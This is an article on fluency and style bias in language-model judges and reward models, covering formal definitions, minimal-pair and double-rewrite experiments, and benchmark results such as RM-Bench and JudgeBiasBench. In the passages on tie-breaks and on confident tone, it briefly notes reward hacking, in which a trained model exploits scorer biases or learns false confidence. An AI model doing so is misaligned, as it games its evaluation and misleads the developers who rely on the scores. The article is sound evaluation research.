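# Fluency bias in language-model judges

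## What is fluency bias in an automated judge?

Fluency bias is the tendency of an automated judge to give an answer credit for polish, structure or confident wording, whether or not the answer is right. The judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and it usually grades answers from other language models. A developer writes a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and the model returns a score or a choice. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM (large language model) judge.

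The practice of using language models as judges spread because chatbots produce open-ended text, which rarely comes with an answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result was attractive because human grading is slow and expensive. In July 2026, Ding (2026) described LLM judges in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* as increasingly the default for evaluating AI systems in companies. Most judges only read text, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines a newer kind that can use tools and gather its own evidence.

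In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the developer swaps in a new judge. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, add that a judge has trouble scoring a lone answer objectively without a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer to compare it with. The instructions vary too. One template in Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, has the judge consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and then give one overall number.

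A reward model does a related job when a chatbot is trained. Developers make one by further training a language model on pairs of answers labeled with which one was preferred, until it gives a single score to any answer to a question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly.

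Verdicts of both kinds are used to evaluate, rank and train models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early-grade literacy, has three LLM judges mark short answers and settles disagreements by majority vote. Leaderboards turn large numbers of pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Developers also generate several answers to one question and sort them with a scorer; the system in *RLearner-LLM* (2026) scores each of several candidate explanations before training on preferences among them. A bias in the scorer changes a model's position on a leaderboard and, more seriously, changes the model itself when the scorer is used in RLHF.

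### Task quality and everything else

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the idea of a biased verdict a formal definition. They treat the judge as a function $J$. It takes an instruction $I$, a set of responses $\mathcal{R} = \{R_i\}$ and a context $C$ (whatever else surrounds the responses in the prompt), and it returns a score or a ranking. Let $Q(I, R_i)$ stand for how well response $R_i$ performs the task. An ideal verdict depends on nothing else:

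$$J(I, \mathcal{R}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

Real responses also have attributes $Z_i$ that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, verbosity and formatting, and these can enter the verdict along with the context:

$$J(I, \mathcal{R}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

The judge is biased when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically change the verdict while every $Q$ stays fixed. Fluency bias is the part of this bias caused by polish, structure and confident wording. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses "fluency/style bias" for a preference for eloquent but less accurate answers. That definition is narrower, since a judge can also favour the more eloquent of two accurate answers. Zhou and colleagues use "presentation bias" for the effect of the order in which answers appear, which is a separate problem.

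One example uses a false claim that anyone can check, that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. It pairs the true answer, stated in plain words, with several versions of the false one, each written in a different style.

| Irrelevant attribute | How the false answer appears |
|---|---|
| Length | "After detailed examination of the decimal values", 0.11 is greater than 0.9 |
| Formatting | A bold heading, "Analysis Summary", with the false inequality in bold under it |
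| Confidence | "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" |
| Citation | The same claim on the authority of *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4) |

The arithmetic is equally wrong in every row, so a judge that rejects the bare claim but accepts one of these versions has responded to $Z$.

The citation fits the list a little awkwardly because it claims that a source exists and supports the point. A fabricated citation therefore adds a falsehood as well as an air of authority. It may also affect judges differently. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges pairs in which the wrong answer had the more impressive style. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, chose the correct answer in over 97% of pairs when the wrong one had assertive wording or professional formatting, but in only 78.8% when it had made-up citations.

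### Bias and error

A judge can also choose the wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to estimate $Q$ correctly. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error, and $Z$ plays no part in it. One of their examples is an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 and explains that 7 times 7 equals 36. The correct answer in the pair is just as well written, so a judge that picks the wrong one has failed at arithmetic. Earlier work often counted such failures as biases. Ye and colleagues include "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice faulty reasoning steps, in their list of twelve biases.

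The distinction between ignorance and bias matters when repairing a judge. An ignorant judge needs more knowledge, from a stronger model or a reference answer, whereas a biased one may already have it. Yin and colleagues hold that bias is a systematic preference, and that the model could evaluate fairly but does not by default. This is a hypothesis, though one of their observations fits it well. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its own verdicts for bias towards authority. In the mistakes that remained after the review, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

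A single wrong verdict cannot show which failure occurred, because the output looks the same whatever the cause. Suppose a judge picks "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" over a plainly worded correct answer. The adverb may have swayed the verdict. The judge may instead have compared 11 with 9, in which case it would have picked the false claim without the adverb too. Or it might have picked the false answer because it came first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges on the panel, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers traded places.

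Showing the judge a single pair with and without the adverb gives little evidence of bias, because verdicts also flip in the unexpected direction. Zhou and colleagues altered 4,504 pairs with cues meant to work against the better answer, including style, answer order and the writer's stated identity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118. A surplus of flips in one direction suggests bias, but detecting it requires many pairs.

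Some failures don't fit the classification. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, with their default prompt, accepted an incorrect maths answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one elementary example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when they posed it separately, but made a mistake when shown the candidate answers. The mistake wasn't due to an inability to solve the problem, and nothing in the example suggests that style caused it. The faulty working may have been enough to mislead GPT-4, however it was written.

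### Ties and reversals

A judge may let style decide only when nothing else does, or it may let style outweigh the truth. Take a simple judge that scores each answer as $q + \lambda z$, where $q$ is task quality, $z$ is the amount of polish and $\lambda$ is the weight that polish carries. Of two answers, the more polished one wins when

$$\lambda \, \Delta z > \Delta q$$

where $\Delta z$ is its advantage in polish and $\Delta q$ is its shortfall in quality. If both answers are equally correct and equally good in other respects, $\Delta q$ is zero and any positive $\lambda$ decides the contest, however small it is. This is a tie-break preference. If the polished answer is false, $\Delta q$ is positive and polish has to overcome a real gap. When it does, the result is a preference reversal: the judge chooses a wrong answer over a correct one because of presentation.

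Real judges may not simply add up separate factors, but the same consequence follows. A judge could always choose the better-looking of two correct answers and still never accept a false one. An experiment that finds this preference therefore doesn't show that the judge accepts false answers.

Tie-breaks are a minor problem in a test of factual accuracy but a more serious one in training, because a reward model scores every answer, and polish can raise a score without changing the verdict. Zhou and colleagues warn of reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's biases instead of improving its answers. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more robust reward models they tested, the better answer's average lead over the worse one shrank from 9.15 to 8.54 points when the irrelevant cues were added.

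For something closer to a reversal, an older experiment is still instructive. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in twelve versions, with planned differences in length, factual errors and language errors, and corrected the results by hand. Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1.3 then compared the versions in pairs. The results became Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the expected score of A against B is

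$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

GPT-4 gave factually correct answers with grammatical mistakes an Elo rating of 771. It gave fluent answers of the same length with about three major factual errors a rating of 861. Under the Elo formula, that 90-point gap gives the fluent answers an expected score of about 0.63 against the correct ones. Claude-1.3 ranked the two in the same order. The experts rated the correct answers well above the fluent ones, 1108 to 892, and the crowd workers rated the two almost equally.

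These judges are long out of date, and each Elo rating combines contests against all the other versions, so the figures don't show how often a judge preferred the worse answer. GPT-4 rated fluent answers without errors at 1482, far above the fluent false ones, so it seems to have checked the facts to some extent but penalized bad grammar more than false information.

### When clear writing deserves credit

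One objection is that clear writing is a virtue. A well-organised explanation is easier to follow and use, so a grader who ignores clarity leaves out something readers value. On this view, much of the supposed bias is accurate grading.

The objection is correct for many tasks. $Q$ is quality relative to an instruction, so what counts as irrelevant depends on what the judge is meant to measure. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to grade only fluency and not to penalise false claims, so truth is irrelevant to that grade. The grader in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) only has to decide whether a final answer matches a known correct one, so any credit for style would corrupt the grade. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), the target is the answer that a human evaluator would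 prefer. If people like headings, a judge has to favour headings to predict their choices well, which is legitimate unless someone reads the score as a measure of truth.

Most of the problem comes from prompts that ask a judge to assess several qualities but give one verdict. Wu and Aji's prompt asked GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. GPT-4 rated 100-word answers with several minor factual errors above correct answers half as long, 1206 to 1096. It sometimes preferred answers with major errors to short correct ones even after detecting the errors. Part of this preference can be explained by the prompt's request for detail. Grammar was not among the criteria, so GPT-4's harsh treatment of ungrammatical answers is harder to justify, unless "helpfulness" is interpreted broadly enough to include grammar.

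Wu and Aji proposed rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which improved GPT-4's evaluations of factual accuracy. Scores for separate qualities can still affect one another when a judge gives them together. In an example from the Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a model gave an argument 5.0 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but 4.0 when it also graded the argument on other criteria.

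A confident tone is weak evidence that a language model's answer is correct. A judge that cannot verify a claim might reasonably rely on tone when people are writing, since those who know their subject often write with assurance. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language-model answers with hedging, meaning wording that marks uncertainty such as "probably", were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for answers without it. But hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The cue would probably get weaker in training, since a model rewarded for sounding sure can learn to sound sure about everything.

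The objection is stronger for length, because a longer answer sometimes does contain more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) included pairs in which the longer answer was more complete, and its judges chose that answer 88% to 100% of the time. Some of them also favoured padded answers, but Claude and GPT-4o did not, so a judge can reward completeness without rewarding length itself. A similar distinction applies to clarity. A correctness grade should take muddled writing into account when nobody can tell what a sentence means, but once the claim is clear enough to check, better prose doesn't make it more correct.

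## How can an experiment separate presentation from correctness?

A higher average score for polished answers is weak evidence of fluency bias, even across a few thousand graded answers. The polished answers may also have been more accurate, in which case a judge that scored only on accuracy would have produced the same result. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't separate the two explanations.

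A minimal pair removes this ambiguity. The experimenter takes one answer, changes a single property such as its tone, and gives the judge both versions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a property on a reward model as an average over many such pairs:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

$R$ is the score, $X$ is the question, $Y(1)$ is an answer with the property, and $Y(0)$ is the same answer without it. ATE stands for average treatment effect, which a clinical trial estimates by comparing treated with untreated patients.

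*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A correct one-sentence answer describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition. A wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third version kept the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the added clause raised it by 0.19. This is only one example, and the added clause makes a vague claim of its own, so the second comparison isn't purely about length.

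Pairs of equally correct answers can show only whether a judge uses style to break ties. Testing whether style can make the judge prefer a wrong answer to a correct one requires pairs in which the wrong answer has the better style. The experiment also needs the same answers in matching styles, to show that the judge can pick the correct one when style doesn't favor either.

### Rewriting an answer twice

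Some properties of presentation are easy to change alone. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, added a Markdown bullet before an answer without changing its words. Tone and clarity are harder to isolate, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, but the model tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever change they had requested. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then attribute any benefit of better spelling to the requested change.

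Their solution is to have the model rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original property, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For an answer $y$ that had the property to begin with, the estimate is

$$\delta = R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$$

where $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is the answer rewritten without the property, and $\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)$ is that text rewritten to have it again. The original answer drops out of the comparison. GPT-4o wrote both of the remaining texts, so both have good spelling and its effect cancels.

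Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property whose true effect they knew. Whether a film review starts with a vowel should make no difference to a reward model. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, so the vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the proportion of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

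The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are the same on average in both directions and add to the score independently of the property under study. Corrected spelling probably meets both conditions. Length is more doubtful, because a model has to leave facts out to shorten an answer and find or invent some to lengthen it.

The most striking result in *RATE* concerns length. Across several leading reward models of 2024, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison, but it seems safer to conclude that the simple comparison exaggerates it. Their method estimates an average change in score, which doesn't show how often a wrong answer beats a correct one.

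### Three styles for every answer

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, varies both correctness and style. It contains 1,327 questions (529 in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in programming and 129 in general chat), each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the answers, right and wrong, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger writer's style. For maths and programming, they sampled several answers to each question and used known answers and automated tests to pick a correct and an incorrect one. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. In the safety questions, "correct" means refusing a dangerous request or helping with a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

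*EnGRICH* (2026) presents each answer in three styles. The original is detailed and has Markdown formatting. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. The experiment compares every style of correct answer with every style of wrong answer, which gives nine comparisons per question and 11,943 in all.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
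|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The score for each split is the average accuracy over its three cells. A judge that ignored style would score about the same on every split, while one that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

In October 2024 the best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, so it did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. (The abstract of *RM-Bench* calls 46.6% an average, but it is the Hard score.) Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on Hard. The overall scores also depend heavily on subject. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety, where a refusal looks unlike a harmful reply, but only 28.4% on Hard maths and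 30.7% on Hard programming.

Reward models have since improved a great deal. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8% overall and 86.5% on Hard. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports the same overall figure for that model and 91.5% for its own method, which uses Qwen3.5-27B. Results for prompted judges are older. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 72.5% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 76.1% for their own reward model. They claim to surpass all open-source reward models, but their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2.

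RM-Bench doesn't isolate style perfectly. In chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise version and 351 in the detailed plain one, so the concise version must omit a lot of content. A judge that prefers a long answer with an error may be giving credit for the true information around the error. The wrong detailed answers in chat are also longer than the correct ones, at 406 tokens, so length differs somewhat even between answers in the same style. Comparing detailed answers with and without Markdown is a better test of formatting, because the content should be the same.

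Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how well a reward model works in training. Using four reward models and the chatbots trained with them, they found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the chatbots' performance on maths, programming and safety tasks. The p-value was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### How much weight does style carry?

Scores on the three splits allow a rough estimate of the weight a judge gives to content and to style. Take a judge with these invented results: it picks the correct answer 85% of the time when the styles match, 93% when the correct answer is the polished one, and 70% when the wrong answer is. Polish seems to hurt more than it helps, by 15 points against 8, but accuracy can't rise far from 85%. Log-odds have no such ceiling:

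$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The log-odds are about 2.59 for 93% and 0.85 for 70%. Let the correct answer have an advantage $c$ from its content, and let polish add $s$ to whichever answer has it. Then

$$c + s = 2.59, \qquad c - s = 0.85$$

so $c \approx 1.72$ and $s \approx 0.87$. Content alone then predicts an accuracy of 84.8% when the styles match, close to the 85% in the example. If two answers are equally correct, $c$ is zero and the polished one wins with probability

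$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.87}} \approx 0.70$$

This judge picks the polished answer in about 70% of ties. It chooses the wrong answer 15% of the time when the styles match and 30% of the time when the wrong answer is polished, so polish accounts for about half of the mistakes in the second case.

On easier questions, where content contributes 5 instead of 1.72, the same judge still prefers the polished answer in 70% of ties. But it chooses a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one only 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a wrong answer when the styles match. Even a judge that preferred polish in 90% of ties ($s \approx 2.20$) would choose a polished wrong answer less than 1% of the time if content contributed 7, but 62% of the time if it contributed 1.72. The frequency of reversals therefore depends as much on how easily the judge can detect the error as on how strongly it prefers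 polish, so a rate measured on one set of questions can't be applied to another.

The same arithmetic also works for published RM-Bench scores. The last two columns of the table below are rough calculations that don't appear in the sources. They treat every style difference as equal and pool questions of very different difficulty.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content $c$ | Style $s$ |
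|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | −0.26 |

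The newer Skywork model gained 40 points on Hard, apparently mostly because it is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its style weight fell only from 1.11 to 0.81, so the more elaborate answer would still win about 69% of ties. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) provides the scores for BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a reward model that reasons before it decides. It has a lower Hard score than the newer Skywork model but also a lower style weight.

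*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gave some training pairs more weight than others to reduce the effect of style on Gemma models. The style weight dropped by about two thirds. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, so the overall score barely changed. Among the 20 leading models in *RM-Bench*, SOLAR has the highest Hard score, apparently because it leans towards plainer answers. A high Hard score can therefore come from good judgment or from a bias towards plainer answers, and the gap between Easy and Hard is a better sign of style bias than either score alone.

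### Adding style to the worse answer

Experimenters can also start from pairs of answers that people have already compared, and add the suspect cue to the losing answer. To build JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each type of bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of human preferences. For every type except length, they excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, weakening the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one.

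Rewriting can change which answer is better, so Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the new versions and kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human preference. This left 304 pairs for formatting (which they call "beauty"), 351 for assertiveness, 380 for authority and 362 for concreteness (specific figures and technical terms).

The filter may make the remaining pairs understate the bias. It discards a pair when Gemini 2.5 Pro disagrees with the original preference, which is right if the rewriting changed the quality of the answers. But the added style may instead have biased Gemini's own judgment, and discarding the pair then removes a case that misleads a strong judge.

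The benchmark's main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, counts only pairs that the judge got right before the rewriting:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}$$

This leaves out pairs that the judge already got wrong, perhaps because it lacked the relevant knowledge. "Correct" here means in agreement with the human preference, which covers more than factual accuracy. The table gives the rate, in percent, for several judges, the newest from 2025.

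| Judge | Formatting | Assertiveness | Authority | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 6.6 | 18.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 |

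Formatting had the largest effect on every judge in the table except GPT-3.5-Turbo. Authority had little effect on the stronger judges, even though fabricated citations were the most effective cue against Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The two experiments differ in their questions and in how they insert citations, so neither result shows how judges treat citations in general. Small differences in the table mean little, since Kimi's 1.4% for concreteness, for example, is about four verdicts.

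The rate also counts flips that happen by chance. A judge that tossed a coin would score 50%, because half of its correct verdicts would come out wrong the second time. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the flips in both directions. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, across all the bias types that apply to reward models, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right. Chance could plausibly explain the difference ($p = 0.056$). The model's overall sensitivity rate was 11.4%, but its net loss was only 45 correct verdicts out of 3,004.

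### When the wrong answer is broken

These experiments work only if the wrong answers are what the experimenter intended. In one that Ballı describes, they weren't. He had a language model write a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, and asked three judges to pick the true one. GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an existing set of English questions, so it seemed to be weaker in Turkish.

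The usual checks supported this reading at first. The effect had appeared with 50 texts and persisted with 500. When Ballı had a different model write the answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% (on a set of 200) to 100%, so he concluded that GLM had trouble specifically with the original model's answers. He also noticed that the original model's false answers averaged about two words, compared with roughly 45 for the new one, and included this difference in his explanation.

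Then he read some of the answers. His program had limited the model writing them to five tokens, the same limit it applied to the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B". Of the false answers, 81.0% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course" and 12.2% were copies of the true answer. None was a proper false answer. After he raised the limit, GLM chose correctly every time.

The same fault also distorted the measurement of a real bias. Ballı showed judges the same true answer with and without a bullet. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the plain version and GLM preferred the bullet, whatever the answer's length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred plain text for answers of one or two words and the bullet for longer ones. The truncated Turkish answers and the English ones both averaged about two words, so the judges' preferences looked the same in both languages because the answers were similar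 in length.

Ballı argues that someone has to read a false answer written by a language model to know whether it is suitable. If a program instead makes the false answer by a fixed change to a true one, such as altering a number, another program can check that the change took place. He demonstrated this on 50 sentences, using a program that was supposed to change the first number in each but deliberately failed to in 20. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 failures.

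The demonstration makes his argument look slightly stronger than it is. It tests only for unchanged copies, and the same comparison would have found the 12.2% of copies in his original data. A word count would have pointed to most of the rest if he had not already explained away the short answers. His argument holds better for subtler faults, such as a supposedly false answer that is actually true. RM-Bench automatically checks its maths and programming answers, whereas JudgeBiasBench relies on another language model.

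Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated answers from each source before calculating anything. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is faulty, the number needed to find at least one with confidence $C$ is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

For a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer, a researcher has to read 13 answers if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 answers would have exposed his own mistake at once, but it can easily miss a fault that affects one answer in twenty. A fault that common still matters when the bias under study is only a few points.

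## Do judges prefer formatted answers with the same content?

Most of the judges in a controlled test by Sadman Kabir Soumik, reported in *Judging the Judges*, clearly preferred Markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) to plain prose. He took 50 questions from five domains and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content once in Markdown and once in prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, with a short prompt that let it choose either answer or call a tie. A tie is the right verdict every time, since the two answers say the same thing. The score for each judge is

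$$b = P(\text{prefers Markdown}) - P(\text{prefers plain prose})$$

A judge would score 0 if it always called a tie or chose each style equally often. The five judges were available by mid-2025.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
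| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

A score of +1.00 means that the judge chose Markdown in all 20 of its verdicts on that topic. GPT-4o's overall score is close to neutral because it leaned towards Markdown for factual questions and towards prose for creative writing, and these preferences cancel out. A developer who used it to grade only stories would therefore see a larger bias than +0.10 suggests. Each topic score is based on only 20 verdicts, so the smaller differences mean little.

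This is a tie-break preference, since no answer in these pairs was meant to be worse than the other.

Soumik also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and their preference for one position over the other was at most 0.04. He concludes that position bias is now negligible, but identical answers are easy to call a tie, and order may matter more when the answers differ. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts, GPT-4o called a tie on 4% of pairs when it saw each pair once. When he showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, the figure rose to 21%. Some of those disagreements may be random variation between runs. The Markdown scores average over both orders, so a simple preference for the first answer can't explain them.

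### Is Markdown just easier to read?

Headings and code blocks help a reader more in a maths solution than in a story, and most of the judges' preferences follow that pattern. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real advantage. To test whether people share the preference, he and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs, with the formatting displayed, and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

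The annotators' 57% is weak evidence of what readers want. One of the two annotators designed the experiment, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik discarded a third annotator's verdicts because that person chose the first answer every time. He puts the margin of error on the 57% at about 13 points, so people's true rate could be as high as 70%, close to Llama's 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is too far above 57% for the margin of error to explain the difference, at least if these two annotators are typical.

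The comparison may also make the humans look slightly less biased than they are relative to the judges. Llama picked plain prose in only 3% of these pairs, for a score of +0.70, compared with +0.40 on the full set. One possible reason is that the judges' figures come from the original pairs, which always put Markdown first, while the annotators saw the answers in random order.

*Auditing the Judge* similarly criticizes earlier bias studies in general for not being strongly grounded in what human evaluators prefer. But human preferences don't determine whether a grade for correctness is fair.

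*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (August 2026), the newest benchmark of this kind, rewrites complete research proposals in different styles while preserving their content, then checks whether their scores, rankings or places on a shortlist change. Even a style preference that only breaks ties can matter here, since many proposals may be about equally good and only a few are selected.

### The test of length

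Soumik tested length with the same 50 questions, pairing a short answer with an expanded version, both written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of his paper's four main claims is that all the judges preferred the shorter answers, but according to its abstract and detailed results, three preferred the longer ones. Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12.

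The second set of results is the one to use because an earlier version of the paper scored verdicts by the answer's position in the prompt, assuming the longer answer always came first. In 16 of the 50 pairs, it came second. The revised version checks which answer is longer, but it still includes the claim about shorter answers from before the correction.

Another problem is that the correction raised three judges' scores by the maximum possible amount. Rescoring 16 of 50 pairs can change a score by at most $2 \times 16/50 = 0.64$, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from −0.24 to +0.40, Claude's from −0.76 to −0.12 and Llama's from −0.20 to +0.44. If the verdicts were the same in both versions, these judges chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs, and they would score only +0.12, −0.65 and +0.18 on the remaining 34.

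The 16 pairs are the ones in which the "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't a padded one. This is a rough reconstruction, because other results changed slightly between versions and some verdicts may be new. Still, it suggests that the published scores overstate how much Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favor padding, and understate how much Claude penalizes it.

In the 25 pairs where the longer answer was more complete, Soumik made the shorter answer by cutting a response from about 485 words to about 182, stopping at the end of a sentence. An answer that stops partway through is easy to reject, so the judges' near-perfect results don't show how they would treat a concise but finished answer.

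### Bold text, lists and emojis

An older GPT-4 model preferred formatting at least as strongly. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected chatbot answers that contained a particular feature, removed it, and asked judges and reward models to compare the two versions. They made 200 pairs for each feature and counted a tie as half a win, so an unbiased judge would score about 50%. On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.76 for Markdown would be 88%.

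| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

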